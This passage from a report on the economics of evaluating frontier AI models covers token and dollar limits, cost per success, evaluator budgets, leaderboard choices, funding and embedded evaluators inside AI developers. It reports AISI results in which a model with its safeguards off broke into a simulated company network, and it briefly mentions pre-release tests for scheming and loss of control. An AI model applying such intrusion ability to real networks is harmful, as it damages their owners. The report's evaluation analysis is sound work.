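In June, a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 (the original, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, for nearly 24,000 attempts in all. The study also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests: a set of 71 short challenges and The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. Those results covered some of the same models and several others.

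When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts on the five main benchmarks, the harness showed the agent whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (total tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain over the usual limit | Models still improving at the study's limit |
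| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | One without feedback, two with it |
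| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| Short cybersecurity challenges | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared | Three of five |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, two models' scores levelled off. The oldest model had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

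The small gains in software engineering seem to conflict with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, which reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. It doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or percentage points. The results differ largely because they start from different token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the top of the usual range, which for TerminalBench corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours. The median TerminalBench task has a limit of 15 minutes, so the usual budget for most tasks is probably closer to 1 million tokens, and the 25% figure is the better guide.

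The label "still improving" also covers some very small gains. McFadyen and colleagues applied it if the curve was rising by at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. On TerminalBench, two late successes among a model's 430 attempts with feedback would be enough.

Some of the improvement comes from repeated attempts rather than longer work on one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even without feedback, the researchers gave credit if any of the answers was correct. A person relying on the agent wouldn't know which answer to pick, so these scores overstate how useful it is for exam questions. The problem is smaller in programming, where the agent can often run tests to check its work.

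### Why a low limit hides progress

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt. Agents need thousands of tokens for work a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model given a budget of less than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours.

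A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones new models are starting to solve. AISI measures progress with an 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human time) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On its short cybersecurity challenges, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

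AISI concludes that fixed budgets can systematically understate what agents can do, especially newer ones. The evidence is strong for cybersecurity but mixed elsewhere, as the HealthBench result shows. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time but finds no consistent trend in how much newer models gain from each extra token.

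### Running agents until they stop improving

METR tries to set its limits high enough that they don't affect the result. In the 2025 paper that introduced its time horizons, METR gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off, according to its review of capability metrics. It now runs each agent six times per task, up to a token and time limit, and then checks whether the token budget was sufficient.

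This is a sensible way to find a model's best score, but it makes METR's spending a poor guide to what the tasks need to cost. Once the curve is flat, a higher limit doesn't change the score, so METR has little reason to find exactly where it levels off. It may spend just enough on one model and many times more than necessary on another.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. It succeeds in 60 of them, at an average cost of $3, and the other 40 run until they reach the limit. If every success comes before $10, the score is the same with either of these limits:

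| Limit per attempt | Score | Total cost | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 60% | $580 | $9.67 |
| $50 | 60% | $2,180 | $36.33 |

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI suggests calculating it at several spending limits. Cost per success is high at very low limits, which allow few successes. It falls as the limit increases, then rises again once the extra money mostly goes to attempts that will never succeed. The limit where cost per success is lowest is good for estimating what a task costs in practice, but it is too low for finding a model's maximum ability, because some of the hardest tasks may need a higher limit.

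Raising the limit adds no cost for attempts that finish before reaching the old one. With its 50-million-token limit, AISI spent about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. An evaluator could also start with a low limit, save the state of each unfinished attempt, and later resume only the unfinished attempts with a higher limit.

### Limits have become looser

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the limit on GDPval-AA, its benchmark of professional work, from 100 turns to 250. If the conversation grew as in the worked example and the harness never summarised it, an attempt could read up to about 65 million tokens, compared with 10.9 million under the old limit. The increase in cost depends on how many agents need the extra turns. Claude Fable 5.1 later averaged 60 turns per task on this benchmark, so some of its attempts may well have passed 100.

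The limits in Artificial Analysis's current Intelligence Index range from 50 turns for simple business automation to 1,000 steps for Terminal-Bench-Science. For both Terminal-Bench versions in the index, Artificial Analysis lists limits on steps and time but none on total tokens per attempt. Epoch AI raised its token limit on FrontierMath from 100,000 to 1 million.

These changes make old and new scores harder to compare, since a newer model's higher score may partly reflect a larger budget rather than more ability. Larger budgets don't always matter, though. Nearly doubling the highest budget normally used on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points.

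### Choosing a limit

Tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability need generous spending limits. A well-funded attacker can spend more than a typical benchmark allows, and falling prices will later let others afford the same attempt. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

An evaluation can cost little even with a generous spending limit. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts (also reported in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the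 model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that the public version could do the same to a real company.

At the median cost of $168, 12 attempts come to about $2,000, not including building the network or paying staff. That is far less than the $16,700 or more we estimated for running Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index. But a limit of $168 per attempt would have cut off half of the successful attempts and reduced the score from 100% to 50%.

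Fixed limits make more sense for comparing models or estimating their practical value. A company won't pay $50 for an agent to do a job that a person would do for $20. A limit can also keep a test from becoming too easy. According to METR, AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens because models would otherwise have succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

Evaluators still have to decide which resource to hold equal across models. The same token limit can lead to very different spending, since 10 million cache reads cost $2 on Claude Fable 5.2 and 10 cents on GPT-6 Luna. A dollar limit is fairer for deciding which model to buy, while a token limit keeps price changes from affecting the result.

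Comparisons with people raise the same problem. joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the human experts in PaperBench scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. METR describes an alternative that gives the agent and the person the same amount of money and finds the highest budget at which the agent still does at least as well.

### Publishing the curve

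An evaluator can publish a curve of score against budget instead of choosing a single limit. One run with a high limit is enough to produce it, as long as the harness logs the tokens, turns, time and cost at which each attempt succeeds. Readers can then look up the score at whatever budget matters to them. Both AISI and McFadyen et al. recommend reporting results this way.

Many evaluators don't publish what limits they set, if any. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the five main benchmarks and found that 69% didn't state a token limit, 77% a time limit and 93% a turn limit. Readers can't tell whether those evaluations had no limit or just didn't report it.

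At a minimum, evaluators should publish the limit, whether it counts repeated input, and the share of failed attempts that reached it. In the AISI study's attempts with feedback, 39% of the failures on TerminalBench used up the token budget, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. A higher limit is therefore much more likely to raise the TerminalBench score than the SWE-Bench Pro score.

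## Which evaluations get run, how often and by whom

An evaluator with a fixed yearly budget can afford only so many runs:

runs per year = yearly budget ÷ average cost per run

If a run means one pass through a benchmark, with one attempt per task, the evaluator has to divide them up like this:

runs per year = models × benchmarks × effort settings × harnesses × attempts per task

The evaluator controls everything in the second formula except how often developers release new models.

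### What a yearly budget covers

Suppose a university group has $120,000 a year for tokens and grading, and a run costs $500 on average, about twice HAL's average in 2025. The group can afford 240 runs a year. It tests every new model in one harness at two effort settings. The table shows how many benchmarks it can run on each model, rounded down.

| A new model every | Models per year | Runs per model | Benchmarks with one attempt per task | Benchmarks with three attempts per task |
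| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 4 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Month | 12 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Three weeks | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Two weeks | 26 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The group could run all nine of HAL's benchmarks once on each new model if models came out monthly, but not if they came out every three weeks. Running each benchmark with a second harness would halve the number of models it could cover.

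The actual pace is faster than any shown in the table. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted four frontier launches in eight days. Its changelog lists at least six new evaluations between 28 October and 1 November, covering models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek at two settings each. A group with $120,000 has to skip most models or run very few tests on each.

Costs also vary widely around the average from model to model. In July, a task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $2.75 with Claude Fable 5, about 13 times the $0.21 it cost with GPT-5.6 Luna. A leaderboard can cover many models by testing mostly cheap ones, but claims about the expensive models are usually the ones that most need checking.

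Costs per run have risen during the year too. The Decoder reported in January that GPT-5.2 cost $2,322 to run on the new version of the index, more than any other model. The group's $120,000 would have paid for 51 such runs. At the $16,700 or more estimated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2 on November's version, it would pay for seven at most. Much of the increase comes from harder benchmarks, so runs on November's version would measure things that the earlier version didn't.

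Developers also test unfinished models, which multiplies the number of evaluation runs. EleutherAI's Pythia project released 154 checkpoints (snapshots taken during training) for each of 16 small models, or 2,464 in total. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, by Ghosh, Mai, Channing and Choshen, cites a warning from Perlitz and others that evaluating every checkpoint could cost more than pretraining.

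### What two leaderboards chose

HAL and Artificial Analysis both test many companies' models on agent benchmarks, but they have gone in opposite directions.

HAL has stopped adding models. According to its website, the team has paused updates and is focusing on measuring reliability. HAL had reached 26,597 attempts by April 2026, and the newest model among its top agents is Claude Opus 4.5. The team's reliability study, described earlier, used fewer benchmarks and more attempts per task than HAL.

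Ghosh and colleagues connect the pause to cost, since reducing noise takes expensive repeated runs. Their inference is plausible, but Kapoor and colleagues give no financial reason. Some of HAL's benchmarks had also become less useful for ranking new models. The team declared CORE-Bench solved after Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, scored 95.5% with manual grading.

Artificial Analysis kept testing new models and changed the tests. It lists nine versions of its index in 2026, from 4.0 in January to 5.0.1 in November. Of the ten benchmarks in January's version, only AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination, remains nearly unchanged. Harder successors have replaced three others, and the remaining six are gone.

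The usual reason for dropping a test was saturation, when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. In a January overhaul, Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that VentureBeat describes as staples of AI companies' marketing. The overhaul lowered the top score on its index from 73 to 50. In June, the company replaced two agent benchmarks with newer ones that "better separate frontier models". Saturation is a general problem, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models were taking only months to saturate tests that researchers had meant to last for years.

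The index became more expensive to run as long agent tasks replaced cheap question sets. If cost had determined which benchmarks it included, the changes should have made it cheaper.

Artificial Analysis may keep running a benchmark after removing it from the index. It still runs IFBench, a cheap test of following instructions, on new releases, and it lists GDPval-AA among its additional evaluations. Five of those additional evaluations are agent tests of knowledge work that together need 5,447 attempts per model, compared with 1,552 for the five agent benchmarks in the index. Because the additional tests are outside the index, a new model can get a headline score without them. Cost may be one reason for keeping them out, though the company doesn't say so.

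### Developers' tests and outsiders' tests

Developers and independent testers use many of the same general benchmarks, but they may run them with different settings. According to the talk in Conffab, Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all recently cited Artificial Analysis's results when launching models. Artificial Analysis tries to test every model under the same conditions, while a developer can pick the harness and effort level that suit its own model. A score in a launch announcement can therefore differ from the independent one without either being wrong.

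Independent results on general benchmarks often arrive within days. On one day in October, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon's results at high effort and published an article ranking the model first. It added the results at medium effort four days later, so results for the full range of effort settings may take longer than a ranking.

Risk tests depend on whether the developer grants early access. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these covered long-running autonomy, scheming, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. METR's *Updates* include a summary of a pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates the model's system card (the developer's safety report) 13 days later, and lists Apollo's own tests of the model and its earlier checkpoints.

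Results come later when the evaluator lacks access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records which evaluations involved the developer. METR worked with OpenAI on GPT-4.5 and published its results on 27 February 2025, the day the model came out. It tested DeepSeek-R1 without the company's involvement and published about six weeks after release. Partnership doesn't guarantee speed, though, since METR also worked with OpenAI on GPT-4o and published about twelve weeks after release.

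### How much of this is due to cost

People often name cost as the reason for thin or missing evaluations. The stated reasons are more mixed.

| Decision | Stated reason | Is cost given as a reason? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAL ran most evaluations once | Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model | Yes |
| OpenAI released PaperBench Code-Dev | Many groups can't afford the full benchmark | Yes, according to Ghosh and colleagues |
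| HAL stopped adding models | The team is working on reliability | No, but Ghosh and colleagues infer it |
| Artificial Analysis replaced agent benchmarks | Newer tasks separate frontier models better | No |
| METR did limited testing of o3 | It had little time before release | No |
| Artificial Analysis withholds some results | API failures persisted after repeated attempts | No |

In the clearest cases, cost affects how many repeats evaluators run and whether they run the full version of a benchmark. There is less direct evidence that cost determines which benchmarks or models they choose.

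Time limited METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and more money for tokens wouldn't have changed the release date. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR was concerned it had less time than for earlier models, and that it expected more effort would have produced higher scores.

Staff time can also cost more than tokens. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. At an assumed $15,000 per person per month, their salaries would come to $360,000, more than the $320,000 that Ghosh and colleagues estimate for running all of HAL eight times.

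Money can't buy some kinds of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. An outsider couldn't have done this work even with an unlimited API budget, because the companies weren't selling access to those models.

Contamination also limits which benchmarks evaluators can use. If a benchmark's answers have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may just reflect memorisation. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping the tasks secret, as Artificial Analysis does by running AutomationBench on 657 private tasks. But then only people with access to the tasks can run the test, even if it is cheap.

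Cost still limits who can start running evaluations. In his June talk, Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron said he didn't know whether the company could have afforded its current evaluations in 2023 or 2024. A new company or a small university group has to pay today's prices without the revenue Artificial Analysis has built up since then.

### The accountability argument

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the cost of evaluation has become a barrier to holding developers accountable. They estimate that one PaperBench run, including the judge, costs about $9,500. One run is too noisy to support a strong claim, so a credible study needs repeats. Running six models three times each would cost about $171,000, and running one agent eight times would cost $76,000.

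University budgets rarely include money for frontier evaluations. If only developers can afford reliable results on the most expensive benchmarks, the companies that build the models produce the main evidence about them. Outside checks would become partial, or disappear unless somebody subsidised them.

Ghosh and colleagues see this as an extension of an older gap in computing resources. They cite Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who found that industry's models in 2021 were 29 times larger than academic ones by number of parameters. Academics who couldn't train such models could at least test them, but on this account they are now losing that ability too.

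The argument is strong for benchmarks such as PaperBench, where a single run costs thousands of dollars, but weaker for GAIA. The GAIA run said to cost more than a graduate student's yearly travel budget was the most expensive one, and the run with the best score cost far less.

The financial barrier that Ghosh and colleagues describe mostly affects universities, journalists and small nonprofits. They also include government AI safety institutes among the groups that run out of money before they run into technical limits, but the UK institute doesn't fit that description well, since it could afford 50 million tokens per attempt in its cyber tests. METR doesn't fit it well either. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, over 1,700 times HAL's original bill, although METR has to pay for much more than tokens.

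### Replies to the argument

Evaluations cost far less than training. Ghosh and colleagues assume that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million, so HAL's entire $40,000 bill is less than a tenth of a percent of that. Developers, who have the training budgets, could easily pay for outside testing, but outside evaluators have to pay for it themselves, and some universities can't afford to.

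In parts of science where models are small, evaluation can also cost far more than training a single model. The Well is a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets for testing models that simulate physical systems. Its protocol trains each new model design on every dataset at five learning rates, and each run takes 12 hours on one H100 GPU. The full evaluation therefore takes 80 training runs, or 960 GPU-hours, and costs about $2,400.

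A second reply is that prices fall quickly. In Cameron's data, the cost of reaching a given level on the index often fell by a factor of 10 to 100 within 6 to 18 months. Artificial Analysis found that models close to the frontier became two to three times cheaper in eight days of July. If that trend continues, testing a model with today's abilities could soon cost a small fraction of what it does now.

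However, most of that fall comes from newer, cheaper models matching the performance of older ones. Anyone checking Anthropic's claims about Fable 5.2 has to run Fable 5.2, which gets cheaper only if Anthropic cuts the price. Falling prices therefore help researchers who study how agents behave in general, or who need any model of a certain ability, much more than they help those checking a developer's claims about its newest product. The cost of running the index on the newest models rose over the same year.

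Outsiders could also wait, or test a cheaper model from the same family, and either is reasonable for much academic work. A study of why agents fail at web research, for example, doesn't need to appear in the week of a launch, and a cheaper model may fail in similar ways.

Delaying a safety test is a poor way to save money, because a pre-release test is meant to inform the decision to release. A result six months later can only show whether that decision was a mistake. Testing a smaller model isn't a good substitute either, because the test is meant to find abilities that may appear first in the strongest model. API bills are rarely the main obstacle to this kind of testing, because developers that invite outside evaluators often provide the tokens too. Those evaluators then depend on the developer for money as well as access.

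### Who pays

Most independent evaluation of frontier models relies on some mixture of grants, free credits, commercial revenue, government money and direct support from developers. Each source affects which tests get run.

HAL's grants come from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and three Princeton programmes. METR also relies mainly on donations, and its funders include The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Grants let evaluators work without developers' money, but they make the work depend on a few foundations' priorities. A leaderboard needs money for every new model, which is harder to promise than funding for a single study.

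Developers give evaluators API credits much more often than cash. Kapoor and colleagues thank OpenAI and Google for credits. METR hasn't accepted funding from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, has a similar rule. MINT Research refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but takes credits from six of the companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

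The distinction between cash and credits makes sense, because credits can't pay salaries. But credits are still worth money, and a company could stop providing them after an unwelcome result. They can also skew which models a group tests. HAL's acknowledgements don't list credits from Anthropic, whose models account for several of the leaderboard's most expensive runs. A group with credits from only some companies can test those companies' models many times for free but has to limit its runs of others. Publishing who gave credits, and how much, would let readers check for this skew.

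Commercial testers rely on customers rather than donations. Artificial Analysis serves people choosing AI products, and half of its index covers knowledge work and coding. It doesn't list a dedicated test of dangerous capabilities. That makes sense for its audience, but it means commercial revenue can't be relied on to fund risk tests. Developers also cite its scores at launches, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, although publishing its methods makes favouritism harder to hide.

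Governments can pay for tests that no one else will buy. The UK's AISI runs its own evaluations and helps fund METR, which also has a small contract with the European AI Office for technical help on loss-of-control risks. Public money removes the commercial conflict of interest, but an institute still needs a legal right or the developer's agreement to see unreleased models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

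The newest arrangement is embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to its staff and internal systems. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, equal to the cost of 5,000 projects the size of HAL, though it also has to cover people and facilities.

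*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out two conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. In a pooled system, several companies would pay into a common fund, so no evaluator would depend on the company it was testing. Miles Brundage of AVERI has also suggested pooled industry funding.

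Anthropic's arrangement with METR involves no payment. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions.

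Anthropic can still control much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check the reasoning themselves. Redactions were lighter in METR's earlier report on four developers, where METR stated that, with exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

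OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.
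- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if they affected its conclusions.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce says the access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts this with chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily. He also suggests that Goodfire's part, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks like contract work.

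Some critics think such arrangements can't provide a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is socially too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such personal relationships would disqualify an auditor.

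METR reported both its own limits and Anthropic's redactions, which is some evidence that it isn't simply protecting the company. But it still lacks the authority of a government bank supervisor, because a developer can end a voluntary arrangement and a bank can't send its supervisors away. Free computing removes the cost barrier, but the developer still decides who gets in, what they see and how long they stay.

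### Sharing results instead of buying them again

Ghosh and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy for outsiders, which is to stop paying several times for the same evaluation. A developer may run a benchmark, a university may repeat part of it, an auditor may run it again and a journalist may spot-check the result. Each usually publishes one accuracy figure, often without the prompts, harness settings or individual answers, so the next group can't build on the earlier work and has to start again.

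Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, offers a shared format for evaluation results. It includes standard fields for describing how a run was done, and software that checks files against the format and converts logs from common evaluation tools such as HELM and Inspect AI. A public collection on Hugging Face holds results from dozens of contributors.

Researchers can use shared logs to investigate questions that the original team never asked. Srinivasan and Menzies, for example, used HAL's stored results for the analyses described earlier. A group with stored outputs can try a new judge, calculate error bars or look for common failures, and pay only for the analysis.

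Ghosh and colleagues claim that even a twofold reuse rate on expensive benchmarks would save more than every compression technique combined. That seems too strong, because using each run twice halves the cost, and the task subsets described earlier can save about as much on most agent benchmarks. The claim is more convincing for benchmarks that require training models, which have no general compression method. Unlike subsets, reuse also keeps the results for every task.

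Old logs contain no data on new models, though, so they go out of date quickly when developers release models often. They also can't show how the same model would have done with a higher budget limit or in another harness. An outsider can use a developer's logs to check the grading and the arithmetic, but not to check whether the company left out its worse runs.

Checking a reported score takes at least some new attempts, but not a full run. Suppose a developer publishes logs for 500 tasks and reports a score of 80%. Rerunning 50 of those tasks, chosen at random, would cost an outsider about a tenth as much as a full run and give an estimate with a standard error of about 6 points. That would probably expose a score inflated by 20 points, but not one inflated by 5.

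Publishing full evaluation logs can also ruin a benchmark, because they contain the tasks and often the answers. HAL encrypts its complete logs of agents' model calls and releases them with a decryption script, so people can read them but automated scrapers are less likely to collect them as training data. Private test sets need stricter protection, which makes their results among the hardest for outsiders to reuse, even though they are the hardest to contaminate.
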